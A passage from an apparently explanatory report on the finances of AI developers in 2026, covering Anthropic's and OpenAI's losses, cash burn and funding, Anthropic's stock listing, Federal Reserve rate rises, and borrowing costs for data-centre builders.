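| Borrowing | Mostly shares at AI developers, with long computing contracts that bind them much as WeWork's leases did; fewer but larger loans to startups than in 2021 |
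| Survival | Too early to count for AI; 41 percent of all US startups worth $1 billion or more had raised nothing since 2022 or earlier |

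## 2026: how far Anthropic and OpenAI are from profit

Operating loss and cash burn are better guides than net loss to how long a company can last, because net loss includes changes in the value of securities, which use no cash. Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, far more than OpenAI's $38.5 billion for the whole of 2025. But Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI expects to burn about $45 billion in 2026.

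### Anthropic's $104 billion loss

Most of Anthropic's loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a startup $100 through a note that converts into ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the share price rises to $40, the note is worth $400, and the startup records a $300 loss although no money has left it. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the investor receives ten shares. This costs the other shareholders money, because the company has issued $400 of shares for $100, but it doesn't reduce the company's cash.

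Anthropic's notes became more valuable because the company did. Private investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was worth about $1.5 trillion at its November listing. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's US listing filing (S-1), that the notes accounted for $72.4 billion of an $80.7 billion net loss in the first half. Other items outside operations accounted for about $7.6 billion, and the operating loss was $693 million.

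In the third quarter the net loss was $23.3 billion, again mostly from the notes, and the operating loss was $567 million. Over the nine months, operating losses were about $1.3 billion, little more than 1 percent of the net loss. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the notes are in effect already shares. Once they formally convert, the charge cannot recur.

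### Why a second-quarter profit became a third-quarter loss

The table uses quarterly figures from Anthropic's amended filing of November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the filing in detail. The first-quarter amounts are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter amounts. Adjusted operating margin excludes stock-based pay and non-cash donations to charity.

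| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating costs ($ billion) | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating result ($ billion) | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Its operating result fell by about $1.5 billion from the second quarter, less than the donation charge alone. Without that charge, operating profit would have been about 8 percent of revenue in the third quarter, the same as in the second.

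The expensive computing is the more important of the two, because it is likely to recur whenever Anthropic grows faster than planned. It also explains most of the fall in the adjusted margin, which excludes donations. Anthropic has not published how much more it paid for short-term computing than it would have paid on a long contract. If the difference was 50 percent, the same capacity on a long contract would have cost $3.3 billion, which would have turned the operating loss into a profit of about $1.1 billion.

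Lower prices also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

### The November listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. Reports of how much it raised range from $81.3 billion to more than $100 billion because they count different sets of shares. Anthropic (2026) published the share counts in its closing statement the next day.

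| What the total includes | Shares (million) | Value at $83 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The offering as priced on November 18 | 980 | 81.3 |
| Plus extra shares that the banks had an option to buy | 1,127 | 93.5 |
| Plus a private sale to seven companies | 1,440 | 119.5 |

The banks that sold the offering used their full option to buy additional shares, which is common when demand is strong, so the $81.3 billion figure was out of date within two days. Anthropic's cofounders sold about $2 billion of the shares, which left the company about $117.6 billion before fees.

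AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC were the buyers in the private sale, according to *Anthropic行使超额配股权 集资金额将达935亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. All seven sell chips or computing to AI developers or their suppliers, so the $26 billion is partly supplier financing of the kind common in 2025.

Over the summer, investors had expected Anthropic to be valued at $2 trillion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, had fallen 13 percent from its October peak by the time of the sale. Anthropic marketed the shares at $70 to $78, received orders for almost seven times the number on offer, and then raised the price to $83 and offered more shares. Some professional investors stayed away. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices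 above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, quotes Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, who thought the price was too high given doubts about the size of the market and how well Anthropic is protected from rivals.

Anthropic's shares fell 13 percent to $84.51 before trading opened on the second day, which implies a first-day close of about $97. Buyers at the offer price therefore gained roughly 17 percent on the first day, compared with an average of 71 percent for US listings in 1999. Anthropic received a larger part of what investors were willing to pay than most dot-com companies did. By early December the shares had fallen below the offer price, and the company was worth about $1.4 trillion.

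### What Anthropic has promised to pay

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. After $482 million of spending on equipment and buildings, free cash flow was about $3.45 billion. Anthropic generated cash despite an operating loss because about $2.3 billion of its costs were share-based pay and donations. Another $2.3 billion probably came from interest, advance payments from customers and bills that were not yet due. The advance payments and unpaid bills add cash only once, so a quarter with slower growth could bring in much less.

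At the end of June, Anthropic held about $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. By the end of September, it had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line. The June figure plus the proceeds of the listing comes to roughly $240 billion.

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases are much larger, at about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades. Almost all of this is for computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud service. The total equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. WeWork's lease commitments were about 26 times its 2018 revenue, so Anthropic's burden is of the same kind but lighter relative to its revenue.

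It is only partly clear how much of the $895.4 billion Anthropic could cancel. Tully examined seven contracts in the October filing, worth $630 billion in total, and found that $441 billion (70 percent) is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. If the same share applies to the full amount, about $627 billion is fixed.

The next table shows what would happen if Anthropic's revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, or fell by a third to $45 billion. It spreads the payments evenly over ten years and assumes that the contracts replace all of Anthropic's present computing. It also assumes that other cash costs stay near the second-quarter rate, at about $15 billion a year, and that the company starts with $240 billion.

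| What Anthropic has to pay | Cost per year ($ billion) | Yearly result at revenue of $68 billion | Yearly result at revenue of $45 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed part of the seven contracts | 44 | +9 | −14 (cash lasts 17 years) |
| 70 percent of all commitments | 63 | −10 (24 years) | −33 (7 years) |
| All commitments | 90 | −37 (6 years) | −60 (4 years) |

Anthropic could survive several bad years in every case, mainly because it sold so many shares before it needed the money. But the actual payments will not be spread evenly. If most of them fall within five years, the yearly cost doubles and the cash lasts less than half as long.

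Anthropic's low spending on equipment is also about to end. It used to rent finished data centres, whose owners paid for the chips. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will buy the chips and equip some centres itself, which it expects to be cheaper in the long run. Chips and related equipment make up around 80 percent of a data centre's cost, so free cash flow in early 2026 is a poor guide to 2027.

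### Why OpenAI's 2025 loss has several sizes

OpenAI is still private, and its accounts became public through a leak. Zitron (2026) reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using audited documents that the Financial Times verified. Zitron is a persistent critic of the AI industry, but his figures are audited. News stories gave the 2025 loss as about $21 billion or $38.5 billion, depending on which line of the accounts they used.

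| OpenAI's 2025 accounts | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Operating costs | −33.99 |
| **Operating loss** | **−20.92** |
| Higher value of securities that convert into shares | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items | +2.12 |
| Net loss | −60.35 |
| Part of the loss belonging to other owners | +21.82 |
| **Net loss attributable to OpenAI** | **−38.53** |

The $41.55 billion is the same kind of charge as Anthropic's. It covers convertible interests, which investors held before OpenAI reorganised as an ordinary for-profit company in October 2025, and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. The $21.82 billion is the share of a subsidiary's losses that the accounts assign to outsiders who own part of it. These owners were probably the investors and employees who held stakes in OpenAI's for-profit arm before the reorganisation.

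The operating loss of $20.92 billion is the best of these figures for judging the business. Subtracting the whole revaluation from the whole net loss leaves $18.8 billion, far more than the "closer to $8 billion" that TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives for the loss without the revaluation.

According to the accounts, the direct cost of serving OpenAI's customers was $7.5 billion, which gives a gross margin of 43 percent, about the same as the invented company Orchard's. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, billed OpenAI $17.2 billion, which also exceeded its revenue.

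### OpenAI's cash burn and its forecasts

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so the adjusted loss per dollar of sales fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The Financial Times gives the quarter's loss as $13.5 billion, which includes $2.6 billion of pay in shares that the adjusted figure leaves out, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, OpenAI lost more in three months than Anthropic has lost from operations since its founding in 2021.

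The two companies count revenue differently, which makes the gap in sales look wider than it is. Anthropic includes the full price of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those partners kept 20 percent of each sale, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $15.3 billion under OpenAI's method, instead of $17.0 billion. The operating loss would not change, because the partners' fees would also be subtracted from costs.

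The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated in the second half and that the $45 billion forecast is about 80 percent above the earlier one, so the earlier one was around $25 billion. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. It also expects revenue to triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

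OpenAI looks likely to reach the $35 billion in revenue forecast for 2026. Its revenue in the first nine months was about $22.4 billion, and at the end of September its sales were running at roughly $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Even if sales stopped growing, it would come within a few hundred million dollars of the forecast.

OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is much harder to meet. Its cash spending, roughly revenue plus burn, would rise from $80 billion in 2026 to $145 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubles, to $70 billion, and OpenAI spends as planned, it will burn $75 billion instead of the forecast $40 billion.

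Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July 2026 presentation in which OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. It expected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which would require growth of about 49 percent a year after 2027. It projected spending of about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure over the five years, compared with a February target of about $600 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things. That spending alone would exceed the roughly $840 billion in total revenue it expected over the period.

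Partners finance much of the construction, which keeps that spending out of OpenAI's cash burn for now. If they could not borrow, OpenAI would have to find the money itself or do without the capacity.

### How long OpenAI's money lasts

At the end of 2025, the latest date with available figures, OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash. That cash, about $25 billion, would have lasted less than seven months at its 2026 burn rate. OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 and secured commitments for another $11 billion in November. If it has received all of that money, it will have about $113 billion at the end of 2026, enough for 34 months at the burn it forecasts for 2027.

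That is probably too optimistic, because cash burn may rise again after 2027. Subtracting the 2026 and 2027 forecasts from the July total leaves $193 billion for the following three years, or about $64 billion a year. Large rounds also tend to arrive in instalments, as SoftBank's investment did in 2025. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| Case | Cash at end of 2026 ($ billion) | Cash at end of 2027 ($ billion) | Cash runs out |
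|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecasts hold | 113 | 73 | Early 2029 |
| A quarter of the March money never arrives | 82 | 42 | Summer 2028 |
| Revenue doubles in 2027 instead of tripling | 113 | 38 | Summer 2028 |
| Both setbacks | 82 | 7 | Early 2028 |

鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, similarly estimates that the money OpenAI raised in March could run out as early as 2028. OpenAI is therefore in no danger of failing this winter. But it has to raise much more before 2028, and investors normally want a company to have at least a year of cash left when they negotiate.

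### The $20 billion round

In September 2026, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and it reduced the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI secured about $11 billion in early November and gave investors more time to commit. One financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client had shown interest. OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027.

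The missing $9 billion would cover less than three months of this year's cash burn, so the round matters mainly as a sign of financing risk. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion unless opinion of AI improves quickly. Investors who expect a lower price next year have good reason to wait, and when a round fills slowly, other investors come to expect a lower price too.

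Investors can also compare OpenAI's price with Anthropic's. OpenAI is valued at $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic at $1.4 trillion, about 21 times. One investor in both companies told the newspaper that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Their valuations currently differ by 11 percent. In OpenAI's favour, its growth rate caught up with Anthropic's in the third quarter, and business customers now provide more than half of its revenue.

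### Does each model pay for itself?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in interviews that an AI developer can lose money overall even if each of its models is profitable. In his account, each model earns back its training cost, plus a profit, the following year, but by then the company is spending much more to train the next one.

Suppose each new model costs three times as much to train as the last and, in the year after training, earns twice its training cost, after subtracting the cost of serving customers. The company stops increasing its training budget after the fourth year.

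| Year | Cost of training the new model ($ billion) | Earnings from last year's model ($ billion) | Company's result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| 4 | 27 | 18 | −9 |
| 5 | 27 | 54 | +27 |
| 6 | 27 | 54 | +27 |

Every model in the table is a good investment, yet the company loses money every year until its training budget stops growing. In general:

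company's result = last year's training cost × (earnings per dollar of training − growth factor of training costs)

The result here is negative while training costs keep tripling (2 − 3 = −1) and positive once they level off (2 − 1 = 1). The company is like Orchard, but with models instead of customers. If each model earned back only 80 cents per dollar of training, the company would be like Sieve and would lose money even if its training budget stayed constant.

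Neither company publishes results for individual models, so outsiders can test Amodei's argument only roughly. Anthropic's filing reports its revenue per dollar spent on computing, including training, which it calls compute efficiency. This rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and about $5 billion on everything else, and made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion. It was earning enough from existing models to pay for their successors, a better result than Amodei's argument implies for a company whose training costs are growing fast.

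Anthropic's whole history also supports the argument. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so all its training runs have used about $10 billion of investors' money beyond what customers paid. At the third quarter's adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, Anthropic would earn that back in a year.

The adjusted profit leaves out pay in shares, which is a real cost to shareholders. The second quarter may also have been unusually profitable because revenue more than doubled and Anthropic couldn't buy computing fast enough to keep up. In the third quarter it caught up by paying more for short-term capacity, and its margin fell. If its commitments raise computing costs from about $22 billion a year to $90 billion, revenue would be about $187 billion at the second quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs, but about $60 billion at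 the ratio from the end of 2025.

OpenAI's accounts are less encouraging. It spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and had a gross profit of $5.57 billion in 2025, or about 71 cents for each dollar of the previous year's research. Its research spending in 2025 was almost two and a half times the 2024 amount, and sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion, more than its entire gross profit. The comparison somewhat understates the return on research, since models can earn money for more than a year and some of the research was for products OpenAI had not yet released. Even so, OpenAI's 2025 loss came from weak returns on earlier spending as well as from the cost of larger models.

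### Reasons to doubt both companies

Amodei's argument works only if a model keeps earning for long enough, and competition shortens that time. Suppose the model that cost $1 billion to train would have brought in $4 billion in a year and cost $2 billion to serve, leaving a profit of $1 billion. If a rival releases an equally good model after six months and forces the price down by half, sales for the year fall by a quarter, to $3 billion. Serving costs stay the same, so the model earns back its training cost but makes no profit. OpenAI has already cut prices sharply to win business customers from Anthropic, and both companies compete with cheap models that anyone can download.

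So far, customers have responded to lower prices by buying more. OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50 percent in a quarter when it was cutting prices. Anthropic lost $600 million to price reductions, which was under 4 percent of its sales, and the number of its customers spending more than $100,000 a year grew from 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. But demand was growing very quickly during this period, and the effect of lower prices may differ once most large companies already use AI.

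The two companies may never reach the fifth year of the table, because a developer that stops increasing its training budget may lose its customers to one that continues. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to have its models help build better ones, and the company itself expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails.

Training costs cannot triple forever, though, and if money became scarce, most developers would slow down at the same time. Those with cash in hand could then collect the profits from their existing models. Anthropic, with roughly $240 billion, is much better placed to do this than OpenAI. But Google and Meta pay for their models out of advertising profits and could keep spending after Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed.

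Both companies' costs are also more certain than their revenue. Anthropic must pay at least $441 billion whatever happens, while many of its customers pay by use and can quickly cut back. Five customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half its sales go through marketplaces run by three companies that compete with it. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules. It warned investors in the filing that it expects its losses to continue.

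Anthropic could resell computing capacity it did not need, as one cloud company said of its own servers. That was a good defense of its commitments in September, when Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing. By early December, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. Lower rates would reduce Anthropic's short-term bill, but also the resale value of the capacity it has promised to buy for years ahead.

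There is reason to doubt OpenAI's forecasts. Its expected cash burn for 2026 rose by about 80 percent within the year, and its projected spending on computing rose by about 43 percent between February and July. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

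OpenAI's best argument is that its losses are shrinking relative to its sales. Its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell by 41 cents in one quarter, even as prices came down. If revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027 and the burn stays at $40 billion, OpenAI will burn 38 cents per dollar of sales, compared with $1.29 this year. Most of that improvement depends on revenue tripling, and OpenAI will ask stock market investors for money in the first half of 2027, before they can see whether revenue has tripled.

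## 2026: rates rise again and lenders become selective

Anthropic and OpenAI have raised most of their money by selling shares. The companies that build their data centres rely more on loans and bonds, so changes in interest rates affect them sooner. On September 16, 2026, the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point, to 3.75–4 percent, its first increase since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). It kept the rate there on October 28. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported that by December 1 traders fully expected another quarter-point rise on December 9.

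### Why the Federal Reserve raised its rate

In August 2026 prices were about 3.8 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with the Federal Reserve's inflation target of 2 percent. Its economists attributed this mostly to past tariff increases, higher energy and material costs after conflict in the Middle East, and the effect of AI data centres on the price of technology goods, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Unemployment was 4.1 percent and the economy was growing steadily, so the committee had little reason not to raise rates. All 12 members voted for the increase.

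In October the committee voted 10 to 2 to hold rates. Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack wanted to raise them another quarter point immediately, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Many who preferred to wait wanted to see how the September rise was working and whether demand for AI investment would last. Almost all officials still expected to raise rates further, according to the meeting's minutes, as reported in 中财网's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026).

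The policy rate is 3.75 to 4 percent and inflation is 3.8 percent, so the rate after inflation is close to zero. In May 2000, the policy rate was 6.5 percent, three to four points above inflation. Long-term yields have risen much more than the policy rate.

| Date in 2026 | Ten-year Treasury yield | Same yield after expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| September 17 | 4.95% | 2.65% |
| October 7 | 5.36% | almost 3% |
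| November 5–6 | 4.84% | 2.63% |
| November 16 | 5.12% | 2.92% |
| December 1 | 4.98% | – |

The September figures come from 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高，政府及企业借贷规模快速扩张引关注* (2026). The 2.65 percent yield was set at an auction of Treasury bonds whose value rises with consumer prices, and was the highest at such an auction since 2008. The October peak was a 24-year high, according to 金融界's *10年期美债收益率创24年新高，实际回报率近3%，Amundi与Pimco仍逆势加仓* (2026). The inflation-adjusted yields for November come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

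A pension fund can therefore earn almost 3 percent a year above inflation from safe ten-year bonds. In 2021 such bonds paid less than inflation, which gave institutions a reason to buy startup shares. In early 2000 they paid more than 4 percent above inflation, so safe bonds compete less with AI investments now than they did with dot-com shares then.

*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February is in the inflation-adjusted part. Rising prices therefore do little to offset the effect of higher yields on the value of distant profits.

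### How building data centres raises interest rates

AI construction is one cause of the higher interest rates its builders now face. Data centres need large amounts of fast memory, and making it uses factory capacity that would otherwise make memory for laptops and phones. Prices of personal computers and related equipment rose 9.7 percent in a year, according to *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026). Computers make up well under 1 percent of household spending, so the increase directly adds less than 0.1 percentage points to inflation. The wider effect is harder to measure. *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the October minutes, in which several officials saw price pressure spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction".

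AI companies also compete with the US government for lenders' money. Yields on two- to ten-year Treasury bonds rose by about 0.35 percentage points in the weeks before the September meeting, and market commentators cited heavy AI borrowing as one of several reasons. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, had warned of this in January. Fortune (2026) reported that sales of highly rated company bonds could reach $2.25 trillion that year, on top of a federal deficit of about $2 trillion.

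Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May, expects AI's effect on prices to reverse. *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026) reports his view that AI raises demand before it raises supply, and that it will make the economy more productive over the medium term. Even if he is right, AI companies' spending pushes interest rates up in the years when they need the most outside money, and rates ease later, when the survivors need less.

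AI investment also supports the economic growth that lets the Federal Reserve keep rates high. Slok estimates that it accounted for roughly 65 percent of US growth over the past three quarters, though the share is probably somewhat smaller after subtracting imported chips.

### Do interest rates matter for AI?

Some investors argue that higher interest rates hardly reduce AI funding, because someone who expects to earn ten times their money will not give up an investment when borrowing costs rise by a quarter of a percentage point. Discounting supports this for shares, since about 4 percent more profit ten years from now offsets a rise in the required annual return from 25 to 25.5 percent. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, calls demand from AI "largely beyond the Fed's reach". In Donovan's view, the Federal Reserve could offset it only by pushing households and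 small businesses close to recession.

Warsh rejected the argument after the October meeting, telling reporters that "interest rates get in the cracks" and affect almost everything, directly or indirectly. He cited widening credit spreads as evidence, according to Estrada (2026) in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors*. A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on a safe government bond of the same length. Warsh also thought borrowing conditions had tightened since September, though he was "unwilling and unable to call them tight" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

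Donovan and Warsh are partly describing different investors. A small chance of enormous profit can justify buying shares, but it is worth nothing to a lender, who needs the borrower to be able to make its debt payments in an ordinary year.

Suppose an invented company, Kiln, borrows $10 billion to build a data centre and fill it with chips. The first year's interest is $800 million at 8 percent and $1.3 billion at 13 percent. Kiln has to repay the loan before the chips become obsolete, so it makes five equal yearly payments that cover both interest and principal. The data centre earns $2.7 billion a year after running costs.

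| Interest rate | Interest in the first year ($ billion) | Total yearly payment ($ billion) | Left over each year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.80 | 2.50 | +0.20 |
| 8.25% | 0.83 | 2.52 | +0.18 |
| 13% | 1.30 | 2.84 | −0.14 |
| 16% | 1.60 | 3.05 | −0.35 |

A quarter-point rise costs Kiln $25 million in the first year, which it can easily afford. With a five-point rise, it cannot repay its loan. The Federal Reserve rarely raises rates by that much, but lenders can add several points on their own if they start to doubt a borrower, so the credit spread matters more to Kiln than the policy rate.

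### The five largest builders turn to the bond market

Until 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft paid for most of their data centres out of profits. In February 2026 analysts expected them and Oracle to spend a total of $700 billion in 2026, around 70 percent more than in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In the third quarter the five together had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in, according to Goldman Sachs research summarised in 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026).

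By early November the five companies had sold $296 billion of bonds in 2026, including $67 billion in about a week. Microsoft alone sold more than $25 billion, its first dollar bonds since 2017. The $296 billion equals 36 percent of the five companies' capital spending for 2026, which implies spending of about $820 billion, well above the February estimate. Goldman Sachs expects the five to sell another $440 billion of bonds in 2027, and about $300 billion to be borrowed for individual data-centre projects.

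Some of this year's borrowing is for next year's construction. Meta told the US securities regulator that timing was critical and that it needed to secure capital before competitors used up the available sources. Amazon in 2000 and Coinbase in 2021 also raised money before they needed it, and both later benefited. But when five very large borrowers do this at once, they leave less capital for everyone else.

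The bonds are only part of what the five companies owe. Goldman Sachs counts $1.7 trillion of promised lease payments. More than three quarters of that is for leases that have not begun, so it does not yet appear as debt in the companies' accounts. Goldman counts another $1.9 trillion of purchases that the companies cannot cancel, such as computing, electricity and servers. Together, these commitments equal more than four years of spending at the 2026 rate, although some of them overlap with spending analysts already expect.

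The credit-rating agency Moody's calculated in September that the large cloud companies' financial commitments had grown eightfold since 2023, to $2.8 trillion. S&P, another rating agency, warned in October that AI financing had less and less room for error, and later that month lowered its outlook for Meta and the chip maker Broadcom, citing commitments outside their balance sheets. Goldman Sachs thinks these companies' ratings are so high that even several downgrades would not shut them out of the bond market.

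### Loans to a single data centre

Many developers finance a data centre with a project loan. They set up a company that owns only that site, borrows to build the centre and repays the loan from the rent. Lenders cannot collect from the developer's other businesses, so they depend on the tenant's rent and prefer a large company that signs a long lease before construction starts. If the tenant is less established, a richer company may guarantee the rent. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI, less than half the $250 billion reported in July, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026).

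A project loan is riskiest during construction, when the site has no income. If Kiln opens a year late and pays 8 percent, it owes $800 million in interest before its first tenant pays anything. A long delay can also let the tenant cancel the lease. Lenders now study what would let large customers reduce or end their commitments, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026).

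In May 2026, members of a New York Fed advisory panel discussed securitization, in which a bank or developer bundles loans or leases and sells investors a share of the payments. They saw no sign of the complex, layered securities that had featured in earlier financial crises (New York Fed 2026). By October, most Federal Reserve officials were concerned that AI debt was growing fast and that much of it came through complex and opaque arrangements. Their concern covered guarantees and leases as well as securitization.

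Banks and private lenders already hold a lot of this debt. Private funds have financed more than $225 billion of data centres since early 2025, not counting loans secured on chips. At JPMorgan Chase, the category of property loans that includes data centres reached $29 billion at the end of September, or 12 percent of its commercial property lending, up from 8 percent three years earlier.

### Credit spreads: who pays more

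Reuters compared 110 bonds from AI-related companies, all maturing between 2029 and 2033. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) gives the median change in their credit spreads over the three months to early December. The last column shows what each change would add to the yearly cost of $10 billion in new bonds.

| Borrower | Rise in credit spread (percentage points) | Extra interest a year on $10 billion ($ million) |
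|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 | 15 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 | 118 |
| Oracle | 1.78 | 178 |

Oracle's spread rose more than the typical data-centre project's, although Oracle is a long-established software company with large sales. Its debt far exceeds the cash it generates, and it is building data centres for OpenAI, which reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. Oracle's lenders are therefore relying partly on OpenAI's ability to pay, and OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year.

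CoreWeave depends on borrowing even more. It buys AI chips, mostly with borrowed money, and rents them to AI developers and large technology companies. In July 2025 it sold bonds due in 2031 at 9 percent interest. In October 2026 the yield on its 2031 bonds passed 16 percent, so a 9 percent bond would have sold for about 78 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave still pays 9 percent on the bonds it sold in 2025, but it would have to offer close to 16 percent on new ones.

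That yield implies a high chance of default. Safe bonds yielded about 5 percent, so the spread was about 11 points. If lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar in a CoreWeave default, a common assumption, they would lose 60 cents, and 11 points a year would compensate them for a yearly default risk of about 18 percent. Over five years, the chance of default is about 64 percent. Reuters put it at nearly 63 percent, according to Minevich. The true risk is probably lower, because investors also demand extra yield for uncertainty and for holding a bond that is hard to sell.

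Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity through 2032. Lenders still demanded 16 percent, so they either doubted that these purchases would cover CoreWeave's debt or expected other lenders to stop refinancing the debt.

Borrowers in general were not in trouble. In early November, before share prices fell sharply, the average spread was about 0.9 percentage points on highly rated US company bonds and about 3.2 on riskier ones. CoreWeave's spread was more than three times the average for riskier companies.

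### The autumn selloff

Investors began to refuse some AI deals while share prices were still near their peak. *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) reports that SoftBank's energy business and Holtec, a nuclear power company, postponed their stock market listings in September after investors balked. SoftBank did find buyers for high-interest bonds to fund its investment in OpenAI.

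Nvidia's market value reached a record on October 6, and the ten-year Treasury yield peaked the next day. On October 13, sources disclosed that AirTrunk, a data-centre operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, had postponed a listing worth about $1.5 billion in Singapore. Firmus, another AI infrastructure company, had already scrapped its own listing. AsiaOne's *AirTrunk to delay Singapore IPO, WSJ reports* (2026) linked both decisions to concerns about valuations, borrowing costs and how long demand for AI would last.

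Nebius, a competitor of CoreWeave, gave up a plan to sell high-interest bonds in October. It instead borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup, secured by its assets. Lenders were still willing to fund Nebius, but they wanted collateral.

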